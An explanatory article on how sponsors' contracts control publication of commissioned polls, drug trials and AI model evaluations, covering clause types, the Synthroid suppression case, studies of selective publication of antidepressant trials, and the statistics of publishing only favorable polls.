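# Who decides what is published: sponsors' control over commissioned polls, audits and AI evaluations

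## How commissioned research reaches the public

In commissioned research, one party arranges a study and another carries it out, as when a drug company pays a hospital to run a trial, a candidate hires a polling firm, or an AI company lets an outside group test a model before launch. The sponsor pays for the work or grants the access it needs, and the evaluator does the measuring. The subject is usually the sponsor's own product, policy or candidate. The contract between them normally settles who decides whether, when and in what form the results are published. Release is sponsor-controlled if the sponsor decides, and independent if the evaluator decides or a rule requires publication whatever the results show.

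Suppose an opinion poll puts a Senate candidate five points behind. A newspaper that paid for the poll will publish the result, good or bad, because it commissioned the poll to have something to print. The Washington Post had already run 25 polls in 2013 when a member of its polling team told the Columbia Journalism Review that on getting results "we want to blare them through a loudspeaker". A campaign that paid for the same poll doesn't need to publish it, and can show the result to a few people and change its advertising without making the result public.

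Campaigns sometimes reveal a poll they had withheld. In December 2023 Politico published an internal poll (one that a campaign pays for and keeps for its own use) showing the businessman Bernie Moreno ahead in Ohio's Republican Senate primary. About a week later Donald Trump endorsed him. The journalist Askarinam (*In defense of internal polling*, 2024) points out that the campaign's memo also mentioned an unreleased poll from several months earlier, in which Moreno had been weaker. The campaign revealed the older poll because it made the new figure look like progress. Askarinam does not think internal polls are bad, since pollsters who mislead campaigns tend to lose clients. The measurements may well be sound, but the public sees only the results the campaign wants it to see.

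### From contract to press coverage

Commissioned polls, audits and AI evaluations go through much the same stages. The parties agree what to measure, the evaluator collects the data and writes a draft, the sponsor reads it, somebody releases it and the press picks it up. The *Client Public Release Policy* (2021) of the polling company Ipsos covers polls that clients intend to make public. Ipsos must approve every question, the sample and the method before fieldwork starts. After collecting the data, Ipsos writes its own summary, called a "Factum", which gives the sponsor's name, the exact questions, the dates, the sample size and the margin of error. The client gets no data tables until the Factum is ready, which can take a week or more. The client then drafts a press release, and Ipsos checks it, partly for selected figures that misrepresent the study. Once the release is out, Ipsos posts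 the Factum and the tables. It charges $2,500 to $5,000 for this on top of the price of the poll.

This gives the pollster considerable control, but almost all of it is over how the results appear. The client still decides whether they appear, because the pollster posts them only after the client's own release. The ban on picking out figures also applies only within a single study. A client who commissions three polls and publishes only the most favorable one, with every table, does not break it, although this is selective release, since the client publishes some results and withholds others according to what they show.

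The British firm YouGov has shorter rules that divide powers in a similar way. Its *Research Services Terms & Conditions* (2019) make the survey reports the client's property, which the client may publish after sending YouGov the draft. YouGov has 48 hours to correct the account of the method, or longer if the document exceeds two pages. Once YouGov learns that a client has published, it may release whatever puts the client's figures in context, such as the question wording, the weighting and the full answers. The terms give YouGov no such right for a survey that the client never mentions.

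A sponsor can therefore influence what the public learns at every stage. When the study is scoped, it can leave out a question whose answer it would rather not have, and no later rule on publication can recover that answer. It can cancel the study during fieldwork. Once it has the draft, it can comment, ask for cuts or a delay, or, if the contract allows, refuse publication. At release, it chooses the date and writes the first paragraph that reporters read. Ipsos requires the client's press release to refer to the Factum, but reporters still have to look it up.

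### The clauses

Six kinds of contract term do most of the work. Real contracts wrap them in longer language, and one paragraph may combine several.

| Form of control | The clause in plain words |
|---|---|
| Approval right (veto) | You may publish nothing from this study until we agree in writing. |
| Review period | Send us the draft 30 days ahead. We may comment, and then you may publish. |
| Redaction right | Before you publish, take out the confidential information that we mark. |
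| Ownership of data | The data and the reports belong to us. |
| Confidentiality about the funding | You will not disclose that we paid for this work, or on what terms. |
| Silent exit | We may withdraw before publication, and nobody has to announce it. |

A few words in a contract can give a sponsor the power to block publication. In *Publication Concerns & Pitfalls*, a guide for contract staff at the University of Texas, Ramsey edits a sample clause that lets the university publish only "at Sponsor's discretion". The university must send the sponsor each draft thirty days ahead for "purposes of approval", and the sponsor may ask for up to 180 further days to protect possible patents. Ramsey strikes out "at Sponsor's discretion", changes "purposes of approval" to "review and comment" and cuts the 180 days to 60. After the edits, the sponsor still sees each draft thirty days ahead but can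 no longer block publication, and the longest possible wait falls from 210 days to 90. Negotiators who use the University of Texas System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* likewise look for "prior written consent" and "approval" and replace them with "review".

Some contracts give the sponsor a limited veto. One of the sample clauses in University of Nevada, Reno's *554. IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research* requires the sponsor's approval but forbids the sponsor to withhold it unreasonably, and lets the university publish if the sponsor has not responded within thirty days. How much this restrains a sponsor depends on whether a university would go to court to challenge a refusal as unreasonable.

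When a sponsor may only review results before publication, the length of the review matters most. The University of Texas System treats 10 to 60 days as reasonable. The University of Toronto and its hospitals aim to keep delays within 60 days and allow no more than four months. A model clause from the US National Academies allows 45 days for review and up to 75 more if the sponsor wants to file a patent. Trials that run at many hospitals wait longest, because the sponsor usually wants the combined result published first. The Texas checklist accepts 18 to 24 months for that, provided the contract fixes an end date. Such delays irritate medical researchers but would do more damage to a poll, since Ipsos regards any release more than 60 days after fieldwork as no longer new and possibly too late to allow.

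Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*, which academics signed to study the platform's data, is the clearest example of a right to redact without a right to veto. Facebook gets drafts at least thirty days in advance "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data, and after that the researchers may publish. The later *Policy guide* for these researchers, issued under the company's new name, Meta, confirms that the agreement includes no right to pre-approve publications. King and Persily, who chaired Social Science One, the academic body that brokered the access, called this feature critical to the project's independence and "rare for any company to agree to".

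Facebook's right to remove confidential information from research is only as narrow as the definition of that term in its agreement with researchers. The agreement defines "Confidential Information" as any nonpublic information that researchers observe or obtain, including information about Facebook's policies and practices, as long as Facebook designates it confidential. In *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency*, Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues describe asking for political advertising data in March 2021. The company called its agreement "strictly non-negotiable". They were studying how advertisers had used the platform to target political ads in the 2020 election, and they asked whether Facebook could remove that information as confidential. They had not received an answer by the time they wrote the paper.

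Ownership clauses can restrict publication less visibly. The Texas checklist gives the example of a sentence, placed well away from the publication clause, under which the sponsor "owns these data" and may use them for its business goals. An evaluator can then have the right to publish but no data it may use to do so. Toronto guards against this by refusing any contract that would stop researchers from keeping a copy of the data from their own site. Confidentiality clauses cause a related problem when they cover information "disclosed to or developed by" the university, because "developed by" includes the study's own findings. Texas negotiators fix this by adding a cross-reference to the right to publish. Ramsey offers a shorter fix for the sponsor's right to remove confidential information, which is to add "(other than Study results)".

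Disclosure of sponsors varies widely. Ipsos names the client in every Factum. Facebook and its researchers may each disclose their relationship and its purpose after the other has had a chance to review the statement. But a contract can keep its terms or the fact of payment confidential, and readers who do not know a study had a sponsor have no reason to wonder what the sponsor could have withheld.

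Sponsors rarely need a special clause to drop a study quietly. YouGov's client may cancel at any stage for a share of the fee: 25% before the questionnaire is final, 50% before fieldwork, 75% once fieldwork has begun and 100% after YouGov has delivered any results. A client that sees the results and decides not to publish them therefore pays no more than the agreed fee. YouGov reserves the right to make press statements about the agreement, so its terms do not silence it, but neither party has a duty to speak. Facebook's agreement is stricter. Either side may leave on thirty days' notice, and the researchers must then return or destroy the confidential information they hold, which could end the study as well as the paper.

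### Payment and access

Sponsors can control publication through payment, but control over access to a product can be just as restrictive. Some database vendors use their licences to stop customers from publishing test results without permission, even though the customers are paying them. In 1982 the computer scientist David DeWitt ran a benchmark, a standard speed test, on several commercial databases, and Oracle's did badly. DeWitt told Dyck, a technology journalist, that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, called his department chair and demanded his dismissal. The university kept him. According to Databricks (2021), a rival vendor explaining why it was dropping such a term from its own licences, Oracle responded by forbidding anyone to publish benchmarks of its product, and most of the industry copied this "DeWitt clause". Luu, in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking*,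 quotes the Oracle and Microsoft versions, which both require the vendor's prior consent, and notes that IBM allows publication.

Unpaid academics can be in a similar position. For a set of studies of the 2020 US election, outside researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on data that only Meta had. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company did not pay them and they had full independence. Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project throughout, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but a poor model for later collaborations. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, the interviewer quotes his reason, which was that the project had "independence by permission".

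AI evaluation depends even more on access, since only the developer has a model before its launch. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and has said that it had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. The page labels each evaluation as a partnership or as having "no company involvement". Those with no company involvement are of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without asking because anyone can download them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors a fee, which some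 decline, but that all of them sign non-disclosure agreements, so declining the money doesn't remove the restriction on publishing.

A sponsor can pay for a study without controlling its publication. A drug company that signs Ramsey's edited clause pays for the whole study but gets only thirty days to comment and some time to file a patent.

### Why sponsors want control, and a test for the clauses

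Sponsors have legitimate reasons for some of these terms. An invention's owner can lose the patent if a paper describes the invention too early, so even universities that refuse any veto accept a publication delay for patents. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, argues that assessors should sign confidentiality agreements and receive only the minimum information they need, so that training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay protected. Platform data contain personal information about people who never agreed to appear in a study. Campaigns use polls to test messages, and publishing those polls would give the results to their opponents.

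Security is the strongest reason for withholding material in AI testing. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, sets maximum transparency as the default, with three exceptions: test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons; methods for getting round a model's safeguards; and test sets that would lose their value if they leaked into the training data of later models. All three are test materials, so an evaluator can withhold them and still publish how it built the test and what it found. The evaluator can also make the decision to withhold them itself.

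Sponsors can also catch mistakes before publication, since they know their products better than outside evaluators do. OpenAI gives factual accuracy, alongside confidentiality, as its reason for approving publications in advance. Accuracy is a reason to let sponsors read and comment on drafts, but a weaker reason to give them a veto. A sponsor can publish its own corrections if the evaluator ignores them, whereas an evaluator cannot publish a report that the sponsor has vetoed.

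A useful test for any of these terms is whether it protects a kind of information or lets the sponsor act on the content of a finding. A sixty-day patent delay passes because it lasts equally long for flattering and damaging results. Removing users' names also passes. The same distinction appears in Ramsey's contract language, "(other than Study results)", and in Nevada's sample clause, which commits the sponsor to accept publication "independent of a positive or negative outcome". An approval right fails even if the sponsor uses it only to catch errors, because outsiders cannot distinguish that from suppression. The campaign's secrecy also fails, but it is legitimate because a candidate has no obligation to reveal his strategy. The secrecy becomes a problem when he shows the public only one of several polls.

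The test is hardest to apply when the finding itself falls within the protected information. Nevada's sample clause also requires the university to prevent publication altogether if it cannot delete the sponsor's confidential information without harming the paper's scientific correctness. The clause is written to protect a kind of information, but in a bad case it gives the sponsor a veto over publication. The political advertising study ran into the same problem, and any evaluation of an unreleased product will too, because nearly everything the evaluator learns is nonpublic information about that product. In such contracts, who decides what counts as confidential and whether results are exempt matter more than the clause's heading.

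## Clauses that let a sponsor stop publication, measured in drug trials

The effects of publication clauses are easier to study in drug trials than in most research, because several institutions hold the documents. Before a trial starts, a research ethics committee must approve its protocol, which sets out the design and often the terms for publishing the results. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever they found. Researchers who obtain these documents can compare a protocol with the journal paper to see what the paper leaves out, and can use the FDA's file to count the trials that never became papers. Outsiders cannot check campaign polls this way, because they have no list of the polls a campaign commissioned.

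### The Synthroid study

Levothyroxine is a synthetic version of a hormone, given to people whose thyroid makes too little of it. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated the US market, helped by its maker's claims that rival versions were not bioequivalent, meaning that they did not put the same amount of hormone into the bloodstream at the same rate. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to run a trial that would prove this. She seemed likely to support the claim, since she had reported the year before that the hormone content of competing products varied widely, and had preferred Synthroid and one other brand. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, gives the fullest account of what followed. Rennie was an editor at JAMA and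 also worked at UCSF, so he was hardly neutral, but he quotes the contract and cites the letters by date.

Dong signed the contract in May 1988. Its confidentiality clause covered her own data, which were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Ramsey's recommended edit for such clauses, "(other than Study results)", would have removed the veto. The clause broke University of California rules, which gave sponsors at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 for a patent, but nobody at the university checked. Dong assumed that the wording was routine. According to the consumer group Public Citizen's 1996 *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, it was so close to other drug company contracts that she did not have to show it to the contracts office. A university lawyer later read it and told her that it would not stop her from publishing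 and that the university would defend her.

Flint paid $250,000 for the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Dong's team gave 22 women four versions of the drug, two brands and two generics, for six weeks each in random order. The main investigators did not know which version each woman was taking. Company staff visited about three times a year and raised only small problems. In January 1989 Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, asked for early results from a parallel laboratory study. Dong refused because breaking the blinding code would have ruined the study.

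In December 1990 Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, sent Boots the final results of her study, which showed that all four versions of levothyroxine were bioequivalent. Boots then spent four years attacking the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and the statistics, although it had agreed to the statistical methods in advance. Two university reviews in 1992 found only minor problems. In 1994 the company wrote to the chancellor, all the vice-chancellors and several department heads. The university replied in August that it would not suppress the paper.

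Dong had submitted the paper to JAMA that April. Five reviewers read it, and the editors accepted it in November and scheduled it for January 25, 1995. By then the university had a new lawyer, who thought the contract overrode any general right to publish. Public Citizen wrote that a company executive had telephoned one of the researchers and threatened to sue, but the company denied this. The university told Dong that it would not defend her if she published and Boots sued. On January 13 JAMA received her letter withdrawing the paper.

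Boots was then trying to sell its drug business, which the German company BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion and made part of its Knoll subsidiary. A few months later, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor, without crediting anyone who had run the trial. They, too, found the four versions equivalent on the uncorrected figures. They then subtracted each patient's starting hormone level and concluded that the versions differed. Dong's team thought this correction was inappropriate, partly because it produced negative amounts of hormone. The employees' analysis was the only published account of the trial for nearly two years.

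The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, debated whether to ask the company to allow publication. Dong's senior co-author did not attend the debate, partly because the contract also forbade him to discuss the study. The members narrowly rejected the motion.

Pressure from outside the university ended the dispute. In April 1996 the Wall Street Journal published the story. That November the FDA told Knoll it had illegally misbranded Synthroid. The company had promoted the drug with a 48-hour study of healthy volunteers, while telling the agency that nobody had run a proper long-term trial in patients. The FDA answered that Dong's study was such a trial. Within weeks Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and JAMA printed it unchanged on April 16, 1997, more than six years after Dong sent Boots the results. That August the Daily Bruin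 (1997), UCLA's student newspaper, reported that Knoll had tentatively settled with a coalition of plaintiffs.

No court ruled on the clause. Rennie thinks the university could have asked a judge whether the veto was reasonable, and he doubts Boots would have sued, given the publicity. The researchers feared a long court battle in which they might have to defend themselves. Even a legally doubtful clause can stop publication if the evaluator cannot afford to challenge it in court. Rennie also describes the case of Nancy Olivieri, a physician who broke a confidentiality agreement to report that a drug seemed to be failing her patients. She presented her results, but by 1997 her lawyer had advised her not to speak to Rennie.

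Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, defended the veto on medical grounds, saying, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Some of the company's scientific doubts had merit. Rennie himself noted that levels of thyrotropin, the hormone doctors use to judge the dose, varied between versions in individual patients, although average levels were similar. The FDA later rated generic levothyroxine as bioequivalent, and in 2004 three professional groups criticized its method for ignoring thyrotropin, as *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine* (2026) recounts. But JAMA printed Knoll's objections beside the paper in 1997, and could have done the same in 1995 if Knoll had not blocked publication.

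The cost of the delay is harder to establish. Dong's team estimated that switching patients to cheaper versions could save $356 million a year, and the Los Angeles Times put the total loss to consumers at possibly more than $2 billion. Public Citizen estimated the loss at $258 million for 1993 to 1996, using wholesale prices and assuming that Synthroid's market share would have fallen to 25%. Both totals depend on how many doctors would have switched their patients, and one specialist told the newspaper he would keep patients on the version they were taking.

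### How common the clauses are

Rennie called the Synthroid case extreme, but he also cited a survey of more than 2,000 life scientists that JAMA printed in the same issue. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about one in twenty of all the scientists surveyed, said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not show how many of them had acted on a sponsor's wishes.

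The Danish medical researcher Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, the manuscript needed its approval, or both. Another 18 had other constraints on publication. None of the resulting papers mentioned these constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, a fact that only one paper disclosed. In another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. The team also found constraints on publication in 41 of 44 protocols from 2004.

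The researchers had used Danish protocols because they could not get access to British ones. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that a national drug industry body responded with public attacks and finally a formal accusation of scientific misconduct. Later counts, including one by a separate team in other countries, were close to theirs.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these (86%), the company had the right to disapprove or at least review a manuscript, and in 39 (9%) the investigators were free to publish. The remaining 24 referred to separate documents that the team could not see.

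The 86% includes sponsors' rights to review a draft as well as their rights to disapprove publication. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but the wording of many protocols was too ambiguous. An investigator who only has to send a draft for comment is in a far better position than Dong was. Protocols that are too vague for trained researchers to classify may also leave investigators unsure of their rights.

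In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) give a newer count that does separate the terms. The team, which included Gøtzsche, obtained documents for 42 Danish trials approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Companies were the main sponsors of 32 trials, and 29 of those (91%) restricted publication. In the other ten, a company only contributed drugs, devices, staff or money, and one of those trials restricted publication.

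| Trials examined | Protocols that restricted publication | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| 44 in Denmark, approved 1994–95 (Gøtzsche and colleagues) | 40 (91%) | In 22, the sponsor owned the data, approved the manuscript, or both |
| 44 in Denmark, approved 2004 (Gøtzsche and colleagues) | 41 (93%) | Constraints of any kind |
| 456 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, approved 2000–03 (Kasenda and colleagues) | 393 (86%) | Rights to disapprove and rights to review, counted together |
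| 32 in Denmark with a company as main sponsor, approved 2012–13 (Paludan-Müller and colleagues) | 29 (91%) | Constraints of any kind |

Of the 42 trials in the newest study, 30 let the sponsor review drafts and 21 let it delay publication. Investigators could ignore the sponsor's comments in 14 trials but had to comply with them in 13 (31%). A duty to comply lets the sponsor decide what the paper contains, including its conclusions, though it is not formally a veto. Roughly a third to a half of these industry trials therefore gave the sponsor strong control, and most of the rest gave it time to read and object. That fits a 2004 survey of 107 US medical schools, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, where about 85% said they would refuse a contract letting the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish.

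Sponsors could also end many trials before there was a result to publish. Companies had the right to stop 23 of the 42 trials for any reason. They could look at the data during eight trials, and for another 20 the documents did not make clear whether they could. A sponsor with both rights could end a trial that was going badly and attract little notice.

Even the newest of these counts covers trials approved more than thirteen years ago, and its sample leaves out 794 trials that the team could not match to a public registry. Current contracts may be better, although Paludan-Müller and colleagues saw little improvement between 1994 and 2013. They had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish examples of the clauses.

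### What the papers disclosed

Journal articles rarely disclose these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found published papers for 240 of the trials in which the company could disapprove or review manuscripts. Of these papers, 45 reported the arrangement, 177 (74%) did not mention it, and 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they wished. Only 25 papers in the whole sample contained such a statement and had a protocol to check it against, and the statement was wrong in 18 of them.

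A smaller comparison, in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, covers eight trials. Six of the protocols gave the sponsor a role in writing, reviewing, commenting on or approving the manuscript. Four of the six resulting papers stated that the sponsor was not involved in writing. Three of those statements could be literally true, since a company can review or approve a text without writing any of it, but a reader would take them to mean that the sponsor had no say.

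Companies also have influence through authorship. Two-thirds of the papers that Kasenda and colleagues found had at least one industry employee as a co-author, as did 14 of the 37 papers whose authors claimed unrestricted publication rights. An employee who is a co-author can argue for changes from inside the team, whatever the contract allows.

None of the consent documents for the 30 Danish trials with publication constraints mentioned those constraints. People often join trials partly to help future patients, and a trial does little for those patients if its results stay private.

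None of this shows how often sponsors use their powers. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether a company had blocked or changed anything, and they say they cannot estimate the effect on publication. By April 2013, journals had published 61% of the trials with a constraint and 72% of those without. But only 39 protocols had no constraints, and academic investigators rather than companies ran 25 of those trials, so the gap could easily come from chance or from the different kinds of trial.

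### Journals against the regulator's files

A company can keep the authorities fully informed about a drug trial while doctors remain unaware of its results. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of known cases, describes a trial of tibolone, a drug for menopausal symptoms, in women who had had breast cancer. The trial stopped early because the drug raised the risk of the cancer returning. According to a German television program, the manufacturer told regulators, ethics committees and participants. The results did not appear in print for another year and a half.

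The FDA's files make a good standard for judging what journals publish. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's reviews and searched for the matching papers. They classified each trial as the FDA's reviewers had, counting it as positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome that the trial's researchers had chosen in advance.

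The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. According to Psychiatric News, only 3 of these were published as negative studies, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. A doctor who read every published paper would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

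The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. The effect size here is the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. Across the 12 drugs, it was roughly 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated it by about a third. For individual drugs the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%, according to Medical News Today. In the full record the drugs still did better than a placebo, but by less than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

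Unpublished trials account for only part of this. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. No results had been published for 67% of the bupropion trials and 60% of the sertraline trials. Every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial had been published, yet the drug's effect was still about a tenth smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, because authors had reported some analyses and left out others. Publishing every trial is therefore not enough if authors can choose which outcomes to feature.

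Turner and colleagues could not determine whether authors and sponsors had failed to submit papers, editors and reviewers had rejected them, or both. The 32% inflation therefore reflects all the causes of the difference between the companies' full results and the published ones, and a contractual veto is only one possible cause. A company that runs its own trial needs no veto, because it already holds the data and decides whether to write a paper.

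Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found 30 trials with 13,747 patients, of which the FDA had judged 15 positive and 15 negative. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals with the same conclusion, but only seven of the negative ones did. Five of the others, all trials of vilazodone, were never published. Two more were trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA considered negative and the journal article reported as statistically significant.

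| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Positive according to the published papers | 94% (48 of 51) | 71% (17 of 24, counted from the study's list) |
| Negative trials published as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Inflation of effect size in journals | 0.10 (about 32%) | 0.05 (about 21%) |

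The 11% for older drugs comes from the follow-up study, whose count differs slightly from the three in 36 that Psychiatric News reported. Reporting clearly improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the newer group has only 30 trials and one drug accounts for most of the unpublished ones. The effect sizes of 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in journals have overlapping margins of error, and the authors did not formally test the difference. The newer trials were about three times as large, with a median of roughly 440 patients against 148. Large trials are more expensive and involve more hospitals, which may make them harder to leave unpublished.

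### Registration, reporting law and editors' rules

The rules changed twice between the older and the newer drugs. From 2005, investigators had to register their trials, publicly recording that a trial was under way and what it would measure before results existed. A US law of 2007, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, then required the reporting of trial results. Registration lets outsiders notice when a trial goes unpublished or its main outcome changes.

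The 2022 study lists 30 newer antidepressant trials and gives registry numbers for 22, all of which appeared in a journal. Six of the other eight never did. Registration may not explain the difference, because the unregistered trials are probably the older ones, from years when companies published less anyway. Registration did not prevent misreporting either, since both of the desvenlafaxine trials that became positive in print had registry numbers. A changed result comes to light only if somebody compares the registry entry with the paper.

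*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

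Kaplan and Irvin's explanation is that investigators used to measure many outcomes and feature whichever came out well. They point out that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If investigators had been free to feature those outcomes, nearly half the later trials could have looked successful, not far from the earlier 57%.

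The weakness of the comparison is that registration arrived for every trial at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 would fit the data equally well. Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. Trials used placebos about as often as before (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop in positive results. Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some company support, which should have made positive results more likely. Fewer effective new heart drugs were reaching the market, and that explanation is harder to dismiss.

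Their list of trials suggests another explanation. The main outcome in about half of the earlier trials was a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure, weight or artery width. Only four of the later 25 used one, and the rest counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. It's much easier to lower blood pressure than to show that fewer people die. One of the two later successes was a trial of artery wall thickness. Some of the fall in the success rate from 57% to 8% is probably because the later trials chose outcomes that are harder to improve, but the data can't show how much.

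*How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* examined large registered heart trials and found 83 randomized ones with disclosed results. Among these, 55% of the industry-funded trials met their main goal, against 25% of the others. Companies may choose more promising treatments or set easier goals, since the count includes trials that only needed to show that a drug was no worse than its rival. They may also have disclosed their successes more readily, since only about a quarter of the trials in the study had disclosed any results.

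Kaplan and Irvin's result also has limited bearing on vetoes. A public agency paid for most of the work, and investigators published 88% of the trials, so suppression was not the main problem. Their study concerns selective reporting within a trial, as in the fluoxetine papers. When a sponsor can stop a paper altogether, registration helps only by showing that the trial existed, and a reporting law is needed to make the results public.

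The 2007 law created that duty for many US trials. *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, which analyzed the US government registry ClinicalTrials.gov from 2000 to 2020, found results for 36% of the registered trials from 2007, when the registry began to accept them. The share for earlier years was between 9% and 25%. The median wait for results fell from 29 months for trials from 2007 to 12 for 2015 and 10 for 2020. The 2020 figure probably understates the wait, because trials that will report late had not yet reported. The 36% figure is not a compliance rate, because the law covers only some of the trials in the registry.

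The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, advises authors to avoid agreements with for-profit or nonprofit sponsors that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish "when and where they choose". Kasenda and colleagues quote a related proposal that editors should review the contracts and may reject papers over which the sponsor has asserted control. The policy gives investigators an argument when they negotiate, since a company that wants its trial in a leading journal has a reason to drop the veto. But the committee's advice is only a recommendation, and most authors in Kasenda's sample did not disclose their agreements.

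Editors also see only the papers that authors submit. JAMA learned of Dong's contract when she withdrew her paper, and it would never have heard of the clause if Boots had persuaded her not to write it. Ethics committees are better placed to act, because they read the protocol before the first patient joins and can refuse to approve it. Kasenda and colleagues suggest that committees consider publication rights when they decide, and that protocols be required to state any publication agreement. Paludan-Müller and colleagues would go further and forbid restrictions on publication in any research that involves volunteers. They found such restrictions in 30 Danish trials, all of which an ethics committee had approved.

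## How publishing only the best results shifts the published figure

Medical journals overstated the effect of the older antidepressants by about a third, partly because many unfavorable trials were never published. Even if every study a sponsor commissions is sound, publishing only the favorable ones makes the published average too high. Under simple assumptions, the size of the error can be calculated.

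Suppose a pollster asks 600 randomly selected voters about a two-candidate race, and all of them choose one of the candidates. Even a perfectly run poll will miss the true figure slightly, because chance determines which voters it reaches. The standard error measures the usual size of that miss. For a candidate near 50%, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about 2.04 percentage points. The standard error of her lead, her share minus her opponent's, is twice as large, about 4.1 points, because every point she gains is a point he loses. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, the results would form a bell curve around the true lead, with about two-thirds of them within 4.1 points of it.

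The calculations below assume that the polls are independent, that opinion does not change between them, and that random sampling is the only source of error. Real campaign polls have other problems, such as slanted questions and voters who don't answer, so their observed bias may differ from these figures.

### Publishing only results above a cut-off

Take a campaign that publishes a poll only if it shows its candidate ahead. Call the true lead m, the standard error s and the cut-off c, which is zero here. The distance from the truth to the cut-off, counted in standard errors, is z = (c − m)/s. The average of the published results is then

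m + s · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area below z. The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Every poll result equals m + s·t, where t is a random draw from the standard curve, and the campaign publishes the result only if t is above z. The share of polls it publishes is therefore 1 − Φ(z). To get the average t among them, one integrates t·φ(t) from z upward and divides by that share. The slope of φ(t) is −t·φ(t), so the integral comes to exactly φ(z).

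In a tied race, m and z are both zero. The height of the curve at zero is 0.399 and half the polls are above the cut-off, so the fraction is 0.399/0.5, or 0.8. Multiplying this by 4.1 gives an average published lead of 3.3 points, although the true lead is zero.

Suppose a candidate is truly behind by 4.1 points, or one standard error. Her campaign can publish only the 16% of its polls that show her ahead, but her average lead in those is 2.1 points. If the campaign commissions five polls, the chance that at least one shows her ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

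| True lead | Share of polls published | Average published lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 points behind | 2% | 1.5 points | 9.7 points |
| 4.1 points behind | 16% | 2.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Tied | 50% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 4.1 points ahead | 84% | 5.3 points | 1.2 points |

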